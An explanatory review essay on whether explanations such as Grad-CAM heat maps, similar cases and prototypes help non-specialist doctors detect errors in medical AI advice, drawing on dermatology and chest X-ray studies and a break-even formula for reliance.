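# Can explanations help non-specialist doctors catch the errors of medical AI?

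## What the doctor is asked to check, and how success is measured

Medical AI systems propose a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment for an individual patient (the AI advice), and a doctor decides what to do with it. Many systems also display an explanation, which is anything shown with the advice to indicate why the system gave it. The main hope for explanations in the clinic is that doctors who can see the reasons will notice when the advice is wrong. This matters most for non-specialists, who are qualified clinicians working on a disease or a type of image outside their own specialty.

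Suppose a primary care doctor sees a patient who has had dry, reddish patches around the hips for a year. The doctor suspects eczema, photographs the patches and runs the picture through an AI system, which returns "cutaneous T-cell lymphoma", a rare cancer of white blood cells that appears in the skin and can look like eczema in its early stages. The doctor has seen this disease once, as a student, or never. If the advice is right, following it may get the patient diagnosed much sooner. If it is wrong, the patient goes through an unnecessary biopsy and weeks of worry. It would be worse if the patient did have lymphoma and the system returned "eczema", agreeing with the doctor's mistaken guess.

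In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 153 primary care physicians in nearly this position. Each physician diagnosed twelve photographs in free text, and the possible conditions included T-cell lymphoma and Lyme disease. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time.

Doctors like these are the intended users of much medical AI, because specialist-level advice is most useful to people who are not specialists. Dermatologists are also scarce in the United States, and Xu and colleagues suggest that good AI assistance could improve early detection and spare patients needless visits. The FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices, authorised DermaSensor, a device that evaluates suspicious skin lesions, to help physicians who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient to one. The FDA rules out using the device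 as a standalone diagnostic or to confirm a diagnosis, and the maker, also called DermaSensor, says on its website that the result should not be the sole diagnostic criterion.

That leaves the physician to weigh the output against the look of the lesion and everything else they know about the patient. There is sense in this, since a family doctor has the history, can examine the rest of the skin and can always refer. But the job of catching the device's mistakes falls to someone who is on the list of users because they lack a dermatologist's training. An explanation is supposed to make up some of the difference. The main kinds are these:

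- A heat map is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most affected the model's output.
- Similar cases are stored images that resemble the patient's and carry the diagnosis the system proposes.
- A concept-based explanation lists findings with human names, such as "irregular border", that the model detects and uses, or that its makers say it uses.
- Written reasons are sentences from a language model arguing for the advice.
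- Citations point to a guideline, textbook or article that should support the advice.

A confidence score gives a probability but no reason, so Xu and colleagues used the diagnosis and its score alone as the baseline and measured what each explanation added.

### Four conditions for exposing an error

Suppose the patient has eczema, but the system's advice is lymphoma. The explanation can expose this mistake only if four things are true.

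1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the model's output.
2. The error leaves a visible trace in the explanation.
3. The doctor can recognise the trace as wrong.
4. The doctor acts on it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for human oversight of AI in general. Cues to a problem must be available, the overseer must detect and interpret them, and the overseer must then be able to intervene in a way that is feasible in the circumstances. The list above splits the first step in two, because an explanation can lack a cue either when it misrepresents the model or when it represents the model accurately but contains nothing that looks odd.

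Faithfulness is easiest to see with a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease. Imagine that most lymphoma photographs in the training data came from one specialist clinic, whose staff lay a paper ruler beside the lesion. The model may then learn to rely on the ruler. If the doctor's own photograph includes one, a faithful heat map will highlight it, which is an obvious warning. An unfaithful heat map might highlight the patch of skin instead, and the doctor would see a sensible reason for advice that was actually based on the ruler.

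*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that faithfulness doesn't matter much for a single decision. An explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, regardless of how that answer was produced. In the paper's maze example, the AI's answer is that a route to the exit exists, and its explanation is a line through the maze. The user can trace the line to see whether it reaches the exit or hits a wall, without knowing how the AI found it. Of the 29 experiments in the paper's table, only five offered explanations that people could check in this way, on tasks such as mazes and trivia questions. Those five were also the only ones in which explanations clearly helped the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

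This is a good objection wherever the doctor can verify the answer, and a citation to a guideline may come close to allowing that. But Fok and Weld themselves put medical applications among the tasks whose usual explanations do not allow verification. A biopsy would settle the lymphoma question, and an overlay on a photograph cannot replace one. A doctor who cannot verify the answer can only judge the reasons given for it, so it matters a good deal whether the AI's answer was actually based on them.

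A faithful explanation may still not reveal an error. The model can use the right patch of skin and compute the wrong disease from it, and the heat map will look the same as when the advice is correct. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might spot, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of a system's errors were random, they point out, checking individual cases would be pointless, and users should always follow the system if it is better than they are on average and never if it is worse.

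*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of trace that a model's error may leave in an explanation. The explanation may show that the model used something irrelevant, like the ruler, or that it used something relevant in an invalid way. For instance, the model might count a smooth, even border as evidence for melanoma, when doctors learn to worry about irregular ones.

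Either way, somebody has to know that rulers and smooth borders are bad reasons, and Chen and colleagues prove that this knowledge cannot come from the explanation itself. Their argument is roughly that each case has a true answer and a model's answer, and an error is a difference between the two. Existing methods mostly derive the explanation from the model alone. So once a person has seen the model's answer, the explanation adds information about the model but none about the true answer, and therefore none about whether the two differ. To judge whether the model is wrong from what it relied on, the person needs their own knowledge of the task. Someone with no such knowledge does best to follow the model every time. The paper gives the example of an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien learns that the model links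 that string of characters to sports, but not whether the link is sound.

The theorem describes a limiting case, and no doctor is in the alien's position. It also covers only explanations derived from the model, so it does not apply to a citation, which brings in outside text. To get around the limit, Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about past errors to the explanation, such as how often the model has been right when it relied on a given feature. Heat maps and lists of findings do not normally include this information, so under the theorem, a doctor who uses them to detect errors must rely on what the doctor already knows.

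Recognising a bad reason does not guarantee that a doctor will intervene. Gaube and colleagues include authority, skill and willingness in the capacity to intervene, and say that effort, time pressure and cost affect whether an intervention is feasible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions), of which only epistemic access concerns knowledge. Non-specialists may be unable to offer a rival diagnosis, so the useful action for them is often a referral or a biopsy. A doctor who finds the reasons odd but has no better answer may well accept the advice, particularly late in a long clinic.

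An explanation exposes an error only if all four conditions hold, so failures at each step compound. If, for illustration, each condition held for 80% of the errors that met the previous ones, the explanation would expose about 41% of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A doctor could also catch an error without the explanation, by knowing the answer or ordering a test. Improving one step can do little on its own, since even a perfectly faithful heat map doesn't help a doctor who can't tell a good reason from a bad one.

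### Not knowing the disease, the image or the machine

The word "non-specialist" covers several kinds of ignorance, which break the check at different points.

A doctor may not know the disease well enough to judge whether a reason is a good one, even when it is in plain English. For example, they may not know that early lymphoma of the skin looks like eczema, or where on the body it usually appears. Another doctor may know the disease from textbooks but lack skill with the image. Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, which shows many structures that most family doctors have never learned to read. If the explanation lists an "irregular pigment network", the family doctor can look up that this is a worrying sign, but cannot see whether the mole has one. Chen and colleagues give a medical example that requires both kinds of knowledge. To read a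 prostate scan, a doctor must know where the prostate is and that dark areas can mean tumour.

Not knowing how AI works is a separate problem from lacking specialist medical knowledge. A doctor may think a heat map outlines the disease, when it marks whatever affected the model's output, or may not realize that a model could base its answer on a ruler in the image. An excellent dermatologist can make both mistakes, while a family doctor with a computer science degree would probably avoid them but still be unable to diagnose the mole.

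*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies with clinicians and treats clinical expertise and knowledge of AI as separate factors. Expertise was the most studied factor, with 34 studies, while only a handful looked at knowledge of AI. But most of the 34 defined experts by years of experience or level of training, which doesn't separate knowledge of the disease from skill at reading the image. If "experts" resist bad advice better in such a study, we can't tell which of the two protected them, or what to teach other doctors.

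### Uptake and resistance

To find out whether doctors distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, an experimenter needs to know what diagnosis they would have given without it. In the usual design, the doctor gives a diagnosis, sees the advice, and then gives a final diagnosis. Schemmer and colleagues use this sequence to define two fractions.

Uptake of right advice is the share of cases in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right.

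Resistance to wrong advice is the share of cases in which the doctor kept the right answer, out of all those where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong.

They call uptake relative AI reliance (RAIR) and resistance relative self-reliance (RSR). Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A doctor who follows all of the AI's advice scores 1 on uptake and 0 on resistance, and a doctor who ignores all of it scores the reverse, so neither score means much without the other.

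Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Researchers differ somewhat on what counts as over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the definitions and shows that some researchers also count cases where the doctor and the AI were both wrong from the start and the doctor stayed wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because, when advice confirms a doctor's first opinion, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used each definition. They also distinguish reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is an attitude that a person can have without relying on the AI, and vice versa.

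Leaving out cases where the doctor and the AI agree is reasonable as measurement, but awkward for judging non-specialists. A patient with lymphoma whose doctor and AI both say "eczema" appears in neither fraction. A doctor also gets no credit for starting with a wrong answer, seeing that the AI is wrong too, and referring the patient, which may be the best thing a non-specialist can do. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, first answers were right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, only about one piece of wrong advice in nine would enter the resistance fraction, assuming that the doctors and the AI do not find the same cases hard. Doctors in such a group could score high on resistance by keeping their few right answers while still missing most of the AI's errors.

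A hypothetical example shows why the two fractions are useful. A doctor judges 100 cases. The AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20, and the doctor's first answer is right on half of each group. Assume that the doctor never abandons a right answer that the AI confirms, and never finds the right answer when both the AI and the doctor's first answer are wrong. The doctor goes through the cases twice, once with the AI's advice alone and once with an explanation added, with no memory of the first round.

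| | Cases | Right at first | Right after bare advice | Right after advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 68 | 74 |

The explanation raises average accuracy from 68% to 74%. Uptake rises from 20 of 40 (50%) to 30 of 40 (75%), but resistance falls from 8 of 10 to 4 of 10. The doctor gives up six right answers after seeing the AI's advice with an explanation, compared with two after bare advice. The explanation has mainly made the doctor follow the AI more, which improves accuracy here because the AI is usually right.

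Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, apply the same fractions to physicians and also warn that average accuracy can rise even as doctors more often switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. A single combined score for appropriate reliance can be misread in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by two to four points, though they changed how much people followed the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

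### The break-even formula

Whether more following is a good thing depends on how often the AI is right, and the dependence is simple enough to write down. Say that advice adds g percentage points to the doctor's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and costs l points on cases where it is wrong. If the AI is right on a share a of cases, the average change is

a × g − (1 − a) × l,

which is above zero exactly when

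a > l / (g + l).

In the invented example, bare advice raises accuracy from 50% to 75% when the AI is right, so g is 25, and lowers it from 50% to 40% when the AI is wrong, so l is 10. The threshold is 10/35, or about 29%. The advice therefore improves overall accuracy if the AI is right in more than about 29% of cases, even if it is wrong in most of them.

The same formula can be used to work out whether an explanation helps overall, with g and l replaced by the extra gain and extra loss that the explanation causes. Here the extra gain is 12.5 points (from 75% to 87.5%) and the extra loss is 20 points (from 40% to 20%), so the explanation helps only if the AI is right more than 20/32.5, or about 62%, of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the explanation adds the six points shown in the table. At 60%, it would lower the same doctor's accuracy by half a point. A system with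 an overall accuracy of 80% could easily be at 60% on rare diseases, which have few training images and are where the non-specialist most needs help. The formula should therefore use the AI's accuracy on the cases where the doctor will actually use its advice.

The formula also fits real data. Applied to the gains and losses that Xu and colleagues report for members of the public, it gives a threshold of about 58% for written reasons compared with bare advice.

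The gain and the loss can be calculated from uptake and resistance. Under the assumptions of the example, the gain g is the share of AI-right cases that the doctor first got wrong, multiplied by uptake (50% × 50% = 25 points). The loss l is the share of AI-wrong cases that the doctor first got right, multiplied by one minus resistance (50% × 20% = 10 points). A doctor who starts out right on only a tenth of the cases can lose at most ten points to bad advice, however gullible, and can gain a great deal from good advice. The formula will therefore nearly always favor AI advice for a doctor who knows very little about the disease. This is because such a doctor has few correct answers to lose, so the result is not evidence that the doctor can catch the AI's errors.

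The formula counts every error the same, but a missed lymphoma is far worse than a needless biopsy. If the errors that advice introduces are k times as harmful as the errors it removes, the threshold becomes k × l / (g + k × l). With k at 3, the AI in the example would have to be right more than 83% of the time for the explanation to help, so the 80% system is not accurate enough.

### What an experiment has to include

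Nearly all the evidence on these quantities comes from vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians judge prepared cases on paper or screen. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and two in real clinics. In a vignette study, the experimenter knows the true diagnosis, can show many doctors the same case, and can present wrong advice without hurting anyone. In 12 of the 45 studies, the designers wrote the advice themselves. But a doctor looking at a photograph on a website cannot question the patient, has no other patients waiting, and is not held accountable for mistakes. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may weigh advice differently in their real workflow, though it is hard to predict whether they would give it more or less weight.

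A vignette study doesn't bear on the question if the advice in it is always right. Resistance is then zero divided by zero, and the study can't measure the loss l. Following the AI also becomes the same as judging it well, so anything that makes doctors more compliant counts as an improvement, and an explanation that produced blind obedience would score best. A study that mixes right and wrong advice but publishes only the overall average has a milder form of the same problem. Jackson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately.

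Even when a study includes wrong advice, it may have few cases for measuring resistance, because good systems seldom err and only the errors on which the doctor was first right count. Of the 736 decisions Chanda and colleagues collected, 48 were of this kind. Schemmer and colleagues chose cases so that the AI was wrong on half of them. This gives a firmer estimate of resistance, but the average accuracy in the experiment can't be used to forecast results for a system that errs one time in ten. The break-even formula partly corrects this, since a reader can combine the measured gain and loss with the accuracy expected in practice. However, it assumes that doctors would behave the same way at both error rates, which is doubtful because a doctor who sees a wrong answer in every second case has more reason to be suspicious than one who has seen fifty good answers in a row.

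## Heat maps and similar cases

Heat maps, which researchers mostly call saliency maps, are the usual way to explain the output of AI that reads medical images. A common method for making them is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps. A feature map is a small grid of numbers that measure how strongly one visual pattern is present in each part of the image. The network learns these patterns in training, and they may not match anything a doctor has a word for. The network uses the last set of feature maps to compute a score for each diagnosis.

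To explain "lymphoma" for the photograph of the rash, the method takes four steps.

1. Take the network's score for lymphoma, y.
2. For each feature map Aₖ, work out how fast y would rise if the number in each cell rose slightly, and average this over all Z cells. The average is the feature map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set every negative total to zero: heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)).
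4. Stretch the grid to the size of the photograph and colour it in.

A toy example has two feature maps and four cells. The first map responds to scaly skin, with values of 2, 0, 0 and 1, and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to sharp edges, with values of 0, 3, 0 and 1, and has a weight of −0.4, so sharp edges count against lymphoma. The weighted totals are 1.0, −1.2, 0 and 0.1. The heat map replaces negative totals with zero, so it shows 1.0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The second cell, which had the strongest evidence against lymphoma, looks as dark as the third, which had neither feature.

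Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because those areas probably belong to other categories, and they found that the maps localise objects less well without this step. Dropping them makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph, but it hides evidence against the AI's advice, which a doctor checking whether the advice is wrong would want to see.

In the example, step 3 leaves the doctor with one total per cell, so they can't tell whether scale, colour or an edge produced it. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their example, where the heat map marks the cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". Similarly, a heat map over the patch on the hip shows that the patch raised the lymphoma score, but not what the network detected there or why that should indicate lymphoma rather than eczema. The grid is also coarse. It had 14 × 14 cells in the original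 paper's networks, so on a chest X-ray 35 cm wide each cell would be about 2.5 cm wide.

In many networks, the heat map and the score are even more closely related. These networks compute the score by averaging each of the last feature maps over the whole image and adding up the averages with fixed weights. The average heat, before step 3 removes the negative totals, therefore equals the score, apart from constants. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that such a map is an exact rearrangement of the score, so it is not independent evidence about the decision. This is an example of the theorem by Chen and colleagues, since the map only spreads the model's answer over the picture.

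### Similar cases and prototypes

Similar-case retrieval also uses the network's internal numbers. Just before computing its scores, the network reduces the photograph x to a list of numbers, f(x). The system computes such a list for every image in an archive of diagnosed patients and displays the images xᵢ for which the distance ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ is smallest. A prototype is a stored image, or part of one, that represents a typical case of a diagnosis. Some models compute their scores from the patient's similarity to the prototypes, so the comparison is part of the reasoning. Other systems add the picture after computing the scores.

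Similar cases can mislead a doctor in two ways, even though comparing two photographs looks easier than interpreting a coloured overlay. Similarity is calculated from the model's numerical representations of the images, so two images can count as similar because both contain a ruler. Early lymphoma also resembles eczema, so a patient with eczema may look very like a genuine lymphoma case from the archive. A doctor who sees only stored images with the proposed diagnosis will then find a good match even if the diagnosis is wrong, so the match is no reason to believe it.

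Showing the nearest images, whatever their diagnosis, would be more useful. If six of the ten nearest patients had eczema, the doctor would have a reason to doubt "lymphoma" even without being able to tell the diseases apart by eye. The archive's diagnoses come from biopsies and specialists, not the model, so this explanation does add outside information.

Few studies directly compare similar cases with heat maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues in which heat maps were no more effective than showing people the nearest training images.

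### Tests of whether heat maps are faithful

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a simple test of whether a heat map depends on what the model learned. The test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, which erases what the model learned, and then draws the heat map again. A faithful map should change, but some stayed nearly identical. *RoentMod* (2025) notes in its review of such tests that this result suggests those maps trace things like the edges in an image rather than the model's decision.

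In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran this test and three others on eight kinds of heat map for chest X-rays. Every kind failed at least one test. Five failed the random-weights test on X-rays of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and two failed it on X-rays of pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed it on both sets. XRAI, the method whose maps overlapped best with the diseased areas, did not pass it on either set.

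The team also compared the heat maps with a deliberately crude baseline, the average of all the boxes that marked pneumonia in the training and validation data. This average is the same for every patient, yet it matched the true location of the pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods. So a heat map that highlights the lower lungs may look sensible mainly because pneumonia is often there.

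Later work has cast doubt on the random-weights test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that pure noise scores well on it, since noise also changes when it is drawn again. Passing is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Researchers can also alter the areas a heat map marks and see whether the model's output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applied such tests to seven methods on breast MRI. Grad-CAM was one of the two strongest among the methods that explain a particular diagnosis, though which of the two ranked higher depended on how the researchers set up the test.

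Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people can use explanations to find a spurious cue that they don't already suspect. They trained models on hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one category of images as the cue. When the researchers knew the cue and tested an image that contained it, heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The heat maps also sometimes indicated a cue that the model did not use. On images without the cue, the explanation methods could not conclusively distinguish the defective model from a sound one.

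In the accompanying study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed model was fit for use. Those who had not been warned about possible cues could not detect the defect with any of the explanations, including heat maps and influential training images. Heat maps did not help even those who had been warned. The participants were not doctors, but about half had trained a machine learning model themselves, which should have made the task easier for them than for most clinicians. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues. It uses a new way of scoring explanations, so its results concern the information they contain more than whether a person will notice it.

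### Heat maps at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues directly tested whether heat maps can identify wrong advice. They trained two models on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States: a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches). They tested both models on X-rays from the same center, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for each possible finding on each X-ray.

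They first repeated the comparison with radiologists. On the 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also marked, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the diseased area 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The radiologists' own points fell inside it 88.8% of the time.

The position of the heat on the convolutional network's maps gave little warning of bad advice. For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest, where a value of 1 means that it was spread evenly over the image. The median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct findings and false alarms. Fewer than 3% of the network's findings scored below 1, so a doctor would rarely see a map concentrated outside the chest, even though between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false alarms.

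If heat maps revealed errors, a randomly chosen correct finding should usually have a more concentrated map than a randomly chosen false alarm. By chance, this would happen in 50% of pairs. With the convolutional network, it happened in 48% at the training hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the cut-off, was higher for the correct finding in 65%, 61% and 69% of pairs, respectively. For the transformer, Grad-CAM was near chance at all three sites.

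Combining the heat map with confidence added at most about one percentage point on the same scale, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's error detector worse. After accounting for confidence, findings with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital, but more likely to be correct in Hanoi. A rule of thumb about what a "good" heat map looks like could therefore mislead doctors at another hospital.

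This measure is crude because it covers only whether the heat is on the chest. The study doesn't rule out that a radiologist might notice heat on the wrong part of a lung. But whether the heat is on the chest at all is about the only thing a doctor can check without skill in reading X-rays, so the result is especially discouraging for non-specialists.

### An experiment with deliberately biased models

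Real errors seldom show obvious signs, so a fair test of doctors should include some that do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such a test in a vignette study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) each were to be a cause, and a patient could have more than one.

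The clinicians judged two vignettes alone, then six with AI advice, and finally one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Chance decided whether a clinician saw the AI advice bare (231 people) or with heat maps (226 people). In both groups, three of the six AI vignettes came with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had biased on purpose. The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, of which each clinician met one:

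- a high likelihood of pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over;
- a high likelihood of heart failure for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more;
- a high likelihood of COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter.

For the other two diseases, the clinician still got the standard model's prediction.

The heat maps made the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes two of them. For a patient who did have pneumonia, the standard model's map showed a bright cloud over the lung. The researchers had actually trained the biased "pneumonia" model to predict age, and its map highlighted the collarbones, the other chest bones and the spine, where bone density indicates a patient's age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to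 notice them and disregard the model's advice.

The table gives the published changes from baseline, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column adds each change to the baseline.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | baseline | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
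| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

The biased advice did a lot of harm, mostly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, or about a fifth. The interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made things slightly worse, done nothing, or recovered more than half of the loss. The study found no reliable benefit from the explanations, and its results make a full recovery very unlikely. This is a more exact reading than Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

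The break-even formula can be applied here by treating standard advice as right and biased advice as wrong. Advice without heat maps gains 2.9 points when it is standard and loses 11.3 when it is biased, so it helps overall only if the model is free of the bias in more than about 80% of cases. With heat maps, the figure is about 67%. The estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on this difference, but the results with heat maps did not show the pattern in the invented example, where an explanation helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong.

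### Why the heat maps did not rescue the clinicians

The researchers designed the study so that the first two of the four conditions held. The maps marked what the models used, and the marks were in the wrong place. The check must therefore have failed because the clinicians either did not recognise the problem or did not act on it.

Lack of medical knowledge is a poor explanation, at least for pneumonia. All participants treated patients with respiratory failure, so they certainly knew that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the collarbones. The signs of heart failure on an X-ray are less clear-cut, so some participants may have been unsure whether a marked area was relevant to that diagnosis.

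The participants may not have known how to read the heat maps. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. Those participants may have taken a highlighted spine for a technical quirk. The researchers suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that images may be a poor way to show what a model is doing.

This reading fits the numbers better than the headline result implies. If the third who knew about bias had used the maps to avoid the entire loss of accuracy, while everyone else followed the biased advice as before, average accuracy would have recovered by about 3.8 points, which is well inside the interval. The data are therefore consistent with a sizeable minority being able to use the maps. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on the biased vignettes would test this directly.

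It is also possible that many clinicians barely looked at the heat maps. If everyone had ignored them, the two groups' scores would have differed only by chance, and the actual differences of 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 with the biased one are small enough to be chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial that attributes such errors to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, and expects the usual time pressure on clinicians to make them worse. Accuracy scores can't show whether clinicians ignored the heat maps or looked at them and didn't understand. Eye tracking could, as could asking clinicians which part of the X-ray the model had used.

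Finally, some doctors may have noticed that the map was odd but followed the advice anyway because they thought the model could detect something they could not. A doctor who has heard that AI finds patterns invisible to people can explain away any strange heat map this way.

Limited knowledge of AI, inattention and deference to the AI all seem more likely causes of the missed errors than a lack of medical knowledge. That is a problem for non-specialists, who may also lack the medical knowledge.

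### Experiments where heat maps helped more, or not at all

Specialists have done better with explanations in at least one experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those given only the AI's advice reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases) of 79.1%, and those who also had explanations reached 83.8%. The interval for the gain runs from 1.1 to 8.3 points. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms on healthy X-rays. A heat map ought to work in this kind of case, because it shows a radiologist where to look and the radiologist can judge whether there is a lesion there.

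Adding heat maps to AI advice made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in a brain-scan experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review. In the experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI advice, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps.

### Marked regions against prototypes

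A team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in a randomised study published in *Radiology* in 2024. The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious system, "ChestAId", which the researchers described as comparable to experts. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, and came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%.

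In half of the study's conditions, participants saw local explanations, which concern the particular image. These were boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. In the other half, participants saw global explanations, which concern how the system works in general. These showed the patient's X-ray next to a prototype of the proposed diagnosis, with a note that the system had found the two similar. Radiologists on the team made both kinds by hand to imitate a good system, so neither had the technical faults of computed heat maps.

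| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians did clearly better with the boxes than with the other explanation. When it was wrong, the difference could easily have been due to chance, and physicians got only about one case in four right with either explanation. For an X-ray showing a collapsed right lung, physicians gave the correct diagnosis in 153 of 158 readings when the advice was right, but in only 15 of 57 when the system wrongly proposed pneumonia in the lower right lung.

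Compared with prototypes, boxes gain 7.5 points when the AI's advice is right and lose 2.5 when it is wrong, so by the break-even formula they do better overall as long as the AI is right more than 25% of the time. A hospital choosing between the two should probably choose boxes. But their advantage came from more agreement with right advice, and there is no sign that they helped anyone catch an error.

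The timing supports this. Physicians spent roughly 19 seconds on the advice when it came with boxes and 23 seconds when it didn't, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they call "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification, and boxes raised it for both right and wrong advice. When the advice was right, boxes improved non-radiologists' accuracy only if the system stated high confidence, and radiologists' accuracy only if it stated low confidence.

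The study had no group that got advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none. It can't measure uptake or resistance either, because the physicians did not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the explanations in those cases.

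### Errors that a heat map can and cannot expose

The easiest error to see on a heat map is reliance on a spurious cue in a separate part of the image, such as a ruler beside a rash, because spotting it takes no knowledge of dermatology. The next easiest is reliance on the wrong part of the body, which takes some knowledge of anatomy to spot. Judging whether the map highlights the right structure within a lung or a mole takes a specialist's expertise.

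Even the ruler shows up on a heat map only when it is in the picture. Suppose the model has learned to associate rulers with lymphoma, and the family doctor photographs a real lymphoma without one. The missing ruler may lower the lymphoma score enough for the system to return "eczema", a more dangerous mistake than wrongly returning "lymphoma". Grad-CAM cannot mark an absent object, so the map for "eczema" will probably cover the patch of skin and look reasonable.

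A heat map also has no specific region to mark when a cue affects the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and a blur or filter poses the same problem.

If the model uses the right area but draws the wrong conclusion, the heat map still looks correct. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that grades how far a cancer has spread, found a similar limitation. One type of explanation let readers verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but didn't let them evaluate the logic the system used to arrive at a stage.

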